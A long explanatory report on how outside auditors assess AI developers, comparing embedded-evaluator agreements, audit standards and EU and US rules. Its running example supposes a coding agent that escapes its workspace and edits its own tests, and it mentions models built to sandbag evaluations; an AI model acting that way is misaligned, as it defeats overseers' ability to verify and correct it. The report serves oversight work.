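Goodfire's researchers will study the internal computations of OpenAI's models during training to help monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this work is supplementation, and it doesn't fit any of the three briefs. It may well make the models safer, but a client shouldn't count it as an independent audit.

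### The terms compared

The table covers the four agreements under which an outside group will publish its own assessment without needing the developer's approval. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is the source for the payment entries in both METR columns.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | METR | Four agreed claims | METR, within one training run | Agreed review of OpenAI's alignment tests |
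| Staff and duration | Six people; duration unclear | Six people, four months | Unclear | Team size unclear; six weeks |
| Records | Most of what internal risk teams see, apart from the excluded categories | Selected models, training data, test results and flagged behaviours in the first stage | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
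| Staff interviews | Staff encouraged to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before others talk in substance | Not among the listed access | Researchers who can provide context |
| Payment | None; METR accepts free access and model use | Unclear | None; METR accepts free access and model use | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, as announced in October | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
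| What the auditor may say about refusals | May publicly challenge redactions | May report refused attestations and the effect of redactions | Unclear | Will report declined requests and their effect |

Anthropic's agreement with METR lists the records that are closed to the auditor, while OpenAI's agreements list the ones that are open. This makes little difference for claim verification, because the auditor knows at the start which records bear on the claim. In an open-ended search, the auditor doesn't know in advance which records will matter. If the contract lists only the open records, the auditor has to justify each new request with evidence that may be in the records being requested.

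None of the OpenAI assessments will settle the argument about these terms soon, because Transluce's pilot runs into January and Apollo's four-month assessment will end in 2027.

### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow in scope, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. Access to staff messages also lets auditors see what employees say to each other outside interviews.

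The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed agree with her. Mikita Balesni wrote, in a post that thezvi reproduces, that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. All three researchers argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a personal quarrel with the company, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and know what its auditors had to ask for.

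The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is voluntarily doing this work with credible partners, but says the access is "nothing like employee level". His most serious criticism is that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls METR's scope extremely narrow, but considers the projects a reasonable first step.

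Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company approves members of the assessors' teams and offers each group different terms. The objection to different terms seems weak, because a review of test design doesn't need the same records as a study of a training run. The objection to approving team members is more serious. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are fair grounds. But the developer could also use this power to keep out a critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling why someone was rejected unless it had to give a written reason.

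OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and can request a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

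OpenAI is right that there is no standard, and Anthropic said the same in September. The lack of a standard can explain why the terms vary so much, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI gave less than Altman promised, because Anthropic had given one team something close to an employee's access a month earlier. The critics are clearly right that Transluce didn't get that level of access, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Whether the November agreements are a step back or a first step depends on what OpenAI offers in 2027.

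### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic's arrangement has drawn both criticism and support. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also having to design its own evaluations. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. (Bank examiners also work for the regulator, so the bank can't end the arrangement.) In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the agreement as exactly the oversight people have been asking for.

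Krell is only partly right about the numbers. Six people working 40 hours a week can read 720 session records a week if they spend half their time reading and each record takes ten minutes. A random sample of 300 records will probably include at least one example of a flaw that occurs in one in a hundred sessions, whether the developer has 100,000 sessions or 100 million. Six people can therefore measure how often fairly common problems occur, even at a very large company. But agent transcripts can take far longer than ten minutes to read, and then the team has to rely partly on AI readers.

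Sampling is much less useful for examining the company's conduct. The most important record may be a single unanswered warning, which a random sample will almost certainly miss. Someone has to look for it by following decisions through incident reports, release meetings and interviews, one team at a time. Six people can't do that for a whole developer, so their report should say which teams and decisions they examined. Krell suggests watching whether the number of embedded staff grows as the models become more capable.

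A narrow brief needs fewer people than a broad one. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had red-teamed part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. Reviewing the company's safety practice would have taken more people or more time.

### Clauses to ask for

Under any brief, the contract should list the redaction categories in advance, and "non-public information" shouldn't be one of them. The auditor should be allowed to describe publicly, in general terms, every refused request and every important redaction. Transluce and METR can do part of this. If the developer will accept only one of these clauses, the client should choose the right to report refusals, because without it readers can't tell whether an audit was narrow or thorough.

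The contract should also set a date after which the auditor can publish if the developer hasn't responded. It should let the auditor publish at least an outline of findings about internal-only models, with the model's name and technical details removed if necessary.

For an open-ended search, the client should ask for these clauses:

- The auditor sets the priorities and can change them without permission.
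- The auditor may see all records except those in a short list of closed categories.
- If a finding points outside the agreed scope, the auditor may follow it, and the developer has five working days to object in writing.
- Any employee may speak to the auditor in private, and the auditor doesn't have to tell the developer who did.
- The developer may correct facts learned in interviews, but it can't stop the auditor from publishing them by refusing to confirm them.
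- The audit covers the developer's conduct, including whether it keeps its own safety commitments.

Adversarial red teaming needs less access to staff and old records, but more care over when the auditor publishes a working attack:

- The auditor tests the version that customers or employees actually use, with its tools and safeguards, and the developer reports any change to it during the test.
- The developer can delay publication of the attack's details for a fixed period, such as 90 days, but can't delay the statement that an attack succeeded and how serious it was.
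- The fee includes a retest after the fix, and the report says whether the auditor verified it.
- The developer promises not to take legal action over any test that stays within the written rules.

In claim verification, the developer has usually written the question, so most of the clauses concern the wording and the evidence:

- Before the work starts, the auditor may propose changes to a claim or add a missing one, and the report prints both the original and the final wording.
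- The auditor draws the sample from complete records, including sessions that the developer's monitors didn't flag.
- The developer answers factual questions in a signed statement by a fixed date, and the report lists any it declined to answer.
- If the developer withholds evidence that the auditor needs, the verdict on that claim is "impossible to confirm".

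## Standards and laws on audit scope and independence

The strength of a client's contract with a developer depends on the client's bargaining power. Standards and laws can set a minimum that the developer can't bargain away, but their requirements differ. For each one, a client needs to know whether it calls for an open-ended search, adversarial testing or a check against stated criteria. The client also needs to know who chooses and pays the auditor, what becomes public, and whether anyone can enforce the rule. Accountants have argued for more than a century about whether an auditor must look for wrongdoing, and the newer rules for AI are partly based on their answers.

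### The watchdog and the bloodhound

The manager of Kingston Cotton Mill, an English company, made the business look profitable by exaggerating the amount and value of its cotton and yarn at the end of each year from 1890 to 1893. The auditors took the stock figures from the manager. No account book showed how much stock the mills held at any given time, and spinning wasted 20 to 25% of the cotton, so the figures weren't easy to check. Still, the auditors could have added the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracted the sales, which would have shown that something was badly wrong.

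In 1896 the Court of Appeal decided that the auditors weren't liable. Lord Justice Lopes described an auditor as "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", adapting a phrase already in common use (Chandler 1998, *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor*). In the longer passage reprinted in Going Concern's *#TBT*, he said that an auditor must use the skill and care of a reasonably careful auditor, but doesn't have to start by suspecting that something is wrong and may rely on established employees whom the company trusts.

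The Supreme Court of Canada later applied his test to auditors who had missed a cashier's thefts for nearly six years. Nobody had suspected the cashier, so the auditors had no duty to compare the bank's daily deposit slips with the entries in the cash book.

A watchdog of this kind would be a poor auditor for the coding agent, because it could accept an engineer's summary of the logs as evidence that the agent never left its workspace in 2,000 sessions, unless something looked odd. In both court cases, the trusted employee was deceiving the company.

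### The revised fraud standard

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has tightened ISA 240, its fraud standard for financial auditors. More than 130 jurisdictions use the board's standards. The revised standard, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so most companies' first full audit under it will cover 2027. The version from Britain's audit regulator, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, starts on the same date.

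Management has the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, but the auditor must plan the work to obtain reasonable assurance that fraud hasn't materially misstated the accounts, meaning by enough to matter to the people who rely on them. According to the standard, methods that find honest errors may not find fraud, and fraud by managers is especially hard to detect because they can alter records or override controls. Auditors of AI systems had the same problem in the sandbagging game, where methods that should have worked failed against models built to defeat them.

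Several of the standard's requirements would suit an audit of the coding agent. The auditor must not bias tests towards evidence that supports management's claims or away from evidence that contradicts them. Some of the work must be unpredictable, so an auditor of the agent could ask for sessions from dates the developer didn't expect. Before testing accounting entries, the auditor must obtain evidence that the list of entries is complete. The auditor also compares management's earlier estimates with what happened, and an AI auditor could do the same with the safety claims for the last release. If the company has a whistleblower programme, the auditor must learn how managers deal with the reports, which would give an auditor of the agent a good chance of finding the unanswered complaint about test-editing.

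The most disputed change was the board's removal of a sentence in the old standard that allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had a reason to believe otherwise. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) records that accounting firms objected because the deletion might seem to expand their duties, while regulators wanted the board to delete the same idea from another standard too. The practical change is smaller than the dispute suggests, because auditors still don't have to design tests specifically to look for forged documents, though they must investigate when something makes them doubt a record.

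The board also refused to require a "suspicious mindset", or to add words such as "challenge" and "question", because it wanted to keep an ordinary audit distinct from a forensic one. Financial auditors are therefore expected to be much more alert than they once were, but not to investigate as forensic auditors do. Their work is also not an open-ended search in the sense used here, since they are always checking whether the accounts are materially wrong. An auditor who discovers that a company makes dangerous products may have nothing to report if the products are accounted for correctly.

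The company pays for the audit, and in most countries its shareholders formally appoint the auditor. The public sees the auditor's opinion and, for listed companies, the matters that needed most of the auditor's attention, with a subheading that identifies those related to fraud. Courts and regulators can enforce all of this where national law adopts the standard.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

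Accountants distinguish between two levels of confidence, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. ISA 240 defines reasonable assurance as high but not absolute, and gives no percentage. At this level, the auditor collects enough evidence to state an opinion directly, such as that the accounts give a fair picture of the company. Limited assurance takes less work, and often consists mainly of questioning managers and comparing figures. The auditor then states the conclusion in negative form, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

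Suppose an auditor reads 20 of the coding agent's session logs and interviews two engineers. The auditor could truthfully write that nothing suggested an escape from the workspace. A second auditor who confirmed that the records were complete, tested the logging software and rechecked a large random sample might be able to write that the agent did not escape in those 2,000 sessions. A hurried reader could think the two findings mean the same thing, although the second required far more work.

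Either level of assurance needs criteria to judge against. An accountant can give an opinion on a balance sheet because accounting rules define a correct one. No comparable rules define a safe coding agent, so claim verification fits the accountants' framework best. Red teaming also fits when it demonstrates a failure, because that result needs no opinion. An open-ended search can support strong conclusions about the flaws it finds, but it can't give reasonable assurance that there are no others.

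### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea for AI by defining four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more time and access, and let the auditor rely less on the developer's claims.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Possible deception by the developer | Who audits and who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | One system, over weeks or a few months, with queries to several versions, some documents and interviews with key staff | The auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value | One organisation or a small team, with ordinary disclosure of conflicts |
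| AAL-2 | One or more systems and the company's practices, over months, with internal records and interviews across several functions | The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving anyone | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods and several sources of income |
| AAL-3 | Any model, process or decision, over several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | The auditor can detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer |
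| AAL-4 | All of this continuously, plus hardware, facilities and logs that reveal tampering | The auditor expects a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat | Independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, a developer that lies will probably deceive the auditor. AAL-2 makes some deception harder, because the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and confirms that the tested model is the one customers use. These checks would expose a developer that showed only its best test results, but not a well-hidden second system or trouble in a department the auditor didn't sample.

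The higher levels use compute accounting, or tracking what the developer's computers were doing. If known training runs account for only 80% of the computing power the developer used, the auditor can ask about the other 20%. At AAL-4, auditors also inspect facilities at short notice, test the hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers, and red teams attack the verification equipment. Brundage and colleagues have arms-control treaties in mind, and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China.

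Under one proposal, when a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, meaning that the missing evidence counts against the developer. Financial auditors already do this. Developers would have less reason to withhold records than under a contract that only lets the auditor mention the refusal. The proposal would also need a fair way to settle disputes, since some refusals are justified.

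The paper treats AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-3 would be achievable in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027 at the earliest, both only with significant investment.

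Every level combines claim verification with other work. Red teaming is limited at AAL-1 and extensive at AAL-2. Auditors at every level should be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge, but only AAL-3 gives them the authority to examine any area of concern. An unrestricted open-ended search is therefore available only at AAL-3, which the paper describes as very difficult today.

A single number can also obscure how much an audit varies in access, time, methods and independence, because each level covers all four. METR's work at Anthropic, for example, meets the AAL-3 condition on payment but excludes model architectures and customer data. A client who writes "AAL-2" into a contract should therefore also list the records, interviews and tests it expects.

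Audit conclusions at every level go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. For the coding agent, such changes would obviously include a new model or a longer list of permitted internet addresses. There is no agreement on how much a model's abilities must change before a conclusion should lapse.

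### AEF-1, clause by clause

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote the first standard specifically for outside evaluations of advanced AI, "AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz as the standard's lead author and dates the first version to December 2025. AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work and doesn't prescribe a method, so an open-ended search and a red-team test could both comply.

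Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, looks for loopholes in the standard. Read together with the account in Brundage and colleagues, his criticism gives a fair picture of the main clauses on independence:

- **Payment.** The fee may not depend on the findings. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer can still choose the evaluator and pay the bill.
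- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer. Disclosure helps readers judge the report without removing the conflict.
- **Employment.** The standard includes a check on employment ties. Bak-Coleman objects that it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- **Ownership.** An evaluator must disclose if a competitor of the developer owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling it.
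- **Personal ties and donors.** Bak-Coleman considers the standard too lenient towards family, friends and colleagues, and says it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He illustrates the gaps with an invented case. A founder leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he decides to write a favourable report.

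Job offers are the easiest problem to fix, since a contract can bar employment talks during the audit and for a period afterwards. Rules about shares held by family members are equally routine in other professions. Bak-Coleman's harder objection is that an evaluator may go easy on a developer to be invited back. No standard for evaluators can fix this, because the developer decides whom to invite. Fixing it would take a law that guarantees access or a third party that chooses the auditor.

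With AEF-1, evaluators are largely writing the rules for their own independence. Stosz, who chairs the Forum, is also head of governance at Transluce, which has an agreement with OpenAI. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the members' shared donors and the movement of staff between evaluators and industry. One member's chief executive used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Some of these ties are hard to avoid in a small field, and former insiders often know where to look, but the ties are still a good reason for outsiders to help write the next version.

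### The Forum's stricter conditions for embedded auditors

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026, sets conditions beyond disclosure for evaluators who work inside developers. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator, and the two should have no other significant commercial business with each other. Pay and other rewards must not depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and publishes its methods and findings, the nature of its access, and the broader terms of the agreement.

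A large consulting firm such as Accenture, which owns one of Anthropic's evaluators, would find it hard to comply with the ban on other business. The letter's wording doesn't settle whether Accenture's billion-dollar evaluation partnership with Anthropic counts as "other significant commercial business".

The letter comes closer to an open-ended brief than any of the other standards here. Its scope covers the AI systems, serious incidents of real-world harm, and the developer's training, deployment, oversight and safeguards. It also asks developers to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other and with company staff. But the letter is a request, so its terms bind a developer only if they are written into a contract. The agreements of autumn 2026 included only some of them.

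The Forum also lets the developer choose the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises outside assessments for relying on vendors the company selects. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would address a problem that neither AEF-1 nor the letter solves.

### Certifying the company's procedures

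ISO/IEC 42006 covers a more conventional kind of audit. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to handle AI risks. The certifier checks the company against the requirements in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

For the coding agent, a certifier would check whether the developer has a procedure for staff complaints and follows it. If the sample included the complaint about test-editing, the certifier might find that no manager had replied. But the certifier wouldn't try to make the agent break out of its workspace. A company can have a good procedure for recording risks and still release a model with serious flaws.

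The developer chooses and pays the certifier. The general rules for certifiers forbid them to certify a management system they have recently advised on, which separates advice from auditing more clearly than much of AI evaluation does. The public can usually learn that a certificate exists and what it covers, but doesn't see the audit report. Certification is voluntary unless a customer, contract or law requires it.

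### International guidance on testing

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, concerns the tests themselves. It describes outside evaluators as crucial for businesses and governments to trust advanced AI. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States.

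*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises guidance on automated evaluations. These use repeatable methods and score each answer without direct human judgement, often with a language model as the scorer. They are useful for comparing systems and for repeating a test after an update, but they don't replace an open-ended search or a red-team test.

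The UK AI Security Institute summarises related advice published by members of the network. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would let evaluators withhold dangerous details such as working attacks or questions about chemical weapons. This exception is far narrower than a right to remove any "non-public information". France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited time first work out what decision the result will inform. A client can follow both recommendations when writing the brief, but none of this guidance requires a developer to admit an auditor.

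Testing methods may be too immature for stricter rules. NIST's *Outline* of a planned American testing standard puts specific methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature. A standard that prescribed today's attacks in detail would probably be out of date within a year.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The article doesn't require an outsider to do the testing, so the developer of the coding agent's underlying model could satisfy it with a competent internal red team.

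*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper, distinguishes these evaluations by developers from those under Article 92, which lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is unusual because the developer neither chooses the evaluator nor controls the question. But the Office may use it only in certain situations, such as when the developer's information is insufficient, and has no duty to evaluate every model.

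The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply with Article 55. It goes beyond the Act by calling for developers to have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, and for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours as well as targeted tests. It is the only one of these European or American rules that clearly names both approaches to testing. The open-ended testing covers only the model and its systemic risks, so an unanswered complaint about the coding agent would be outside it unless the complaint had some bearing on those risks.

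The duty to use external evaluators has two main exemptions. A developer doesn't need them for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A developer is also exempt if it has searched properly but found no qualified evaluators, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

Both exemptions are understandable, but both could become too easy to claim. The first depends on a comparison between two models, for which the developer supplies most of the evidence. An update that makes the coding agent less willing to give dangerous advice might also make it better at escaping its workspace. The second depends on what "qualified" means. With so few auditing organisations, a strict definition could leave none available, while a loose one would admit weak auditors. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop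 on this problem and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The developer selects and usually pays the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a shared fund partly because the Code created demand for independent assessments but no reliable way to finance them. Under the Code, evaluators should also get "appropriate" access, a term so general that researchers have since proposed more specific levels. The developer reports the results to the AI Office, but the public gets at most a summary.

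Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the AI Office another adequate way of doing so. The Commission can fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California, Illinois and New York

Jefferson Public Radio reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law on verification organizations, also wants countries and leading AI companies to set up standards committees.

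A registry can help a client find auditors and check their credentials, and standards for verification organisations could exclude the least qualified. As the station describes them, neither law requires a developer to commission an audit or specifies whether the auditor should use open-ended search or adversarial red teaming. A developer can still hire an auditor under a private contract.

Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November 2026 whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to embed evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate AI audit. The definition may matter more, because if California requires embedded evaluators but leaves "audit" undefined, a six-week review of selected tests might count as much as a year of open-ended work.

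Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A fixed schedule would at least prevent a developer from commissioning an audit only when it expects a good result. But a coding agent may change every month, so the client would also need a new check after each major update. The audit criteria matter as much as the schedule, because an auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan is doing claim verification, and a developer with a modest plan could pass easily.

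New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't require an independent audit, though early versions of the bill did. It requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. An outside auditor can verify the claims in a published plan, and the public can compare them with later events. But a client can't assume that a developer has had an outside audit just because it complies with the law.

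### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

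That wording covers conduct as well as models, so the pledge is broader than Article 55. It is also so loose that a company could meet it by hiring an embedded team for a year or a single contractor for a short review. The companies choose and pay the outsider, and no regulator can punish a company that does too little. Before signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord probably matters more for the other four.

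Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. Like the accord, the statement does not specify how deep an evaluation must go.

### The rules compared

"Developer" in the third column means that the developer, or the audited company in a financial audit, can choose and pay the auditor.

| Rule | What it requires of the audit | Who chooses and pays | What becomes public | Binding? |
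|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 240 | A check of the accounts, with active attention to fraud | Shareholders usually appoint; the company pays | The auditor's opinion, with more detail for listed companies | Yes, where national law adopts it |
| AI Assurance Levels | Claim checks and red teaming; authority to examine any concern from AAL-3 | Developer at the lower levels; someone else pays from AAL-3 | A summary or redacted report | No |
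| AEF-1 | Minimum working conditions, with no set method | Developer, but pay can't depend on findings | Conflicts of interest | Only through a contract |
| The Forum's September letter | Assessment of systems, incidents and company practice | Developer, with limits on ownership and other business | Methods, findings, access and terms | Only through a contract |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A check of management procedures against ISO/IEC 42001 | Developer | Usually the certificate only | Only if a contract or law demands it |
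| International network's guidance | Repeatable automated tests | No rule | No duty to publish | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing, which can be internal | Developer | No duty to publish the full results | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Open-ended and targeted testing, with external evaluators unless exempt | Developer | At most a summary | Voluntary, but a route to legal compliance |
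| California's 2026 laws | Standards and a registry for auditors | Developer | The registry | Yes, but with no general duty to commission an audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Unclear | Unclear | Only once its audit duty applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | No independent audit | Not applicable | The developer's account of how it manages risks | Yes, from 2027 |
| White House Accord | An outside assessment of safety practices | Developer | Unclear | No |

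### What no rule requires

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to let an independent auditor search its records and examine its conduct without a set target. The EU Code calls for open-ended testing, but only of models. The Forum's letter and AAL-3 would cover the company's conduct, but both are voluntary. A developer could therefore comply with Article 55, hold an ISO certificate and honour the White House Accord even if no outsider ever followed up the unanswered complaint about the coding agent.

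The AI rules in the table also generally let the audited company choose its auditor, whereas Gujarat's regulator now requires random assignment for pollution audits. Article 92 is the closest exception because it lets the AI Office send its own experts, but it applies only when the Office decides to act. AAL-4 would require independently selected teams, but meeting it is voluntary.

There is no clear legal duty to measure how well an audit finds flaws. The EU Code requires external evaluators to be qualified, but no binding rule requires them to be tested on planted flaws or to report the share they missed. Public reports don't have to state how many times the evaluator tried an attack before counting it as a failure. Two audits can therefore satisfy the same law and produce the same clean summary even if one finds a much larger share of the flaws than the other.

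Finally, the law rarely requires a retest after a developer fixes a flaw. Article 55 requires developers to reduce the systemic risks they identify, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who found a flaw will test the fix. If a tester gets the coding agent out of its workspace and the developer says it has fixed the flaw, the client has to rely on the contract for a retest.
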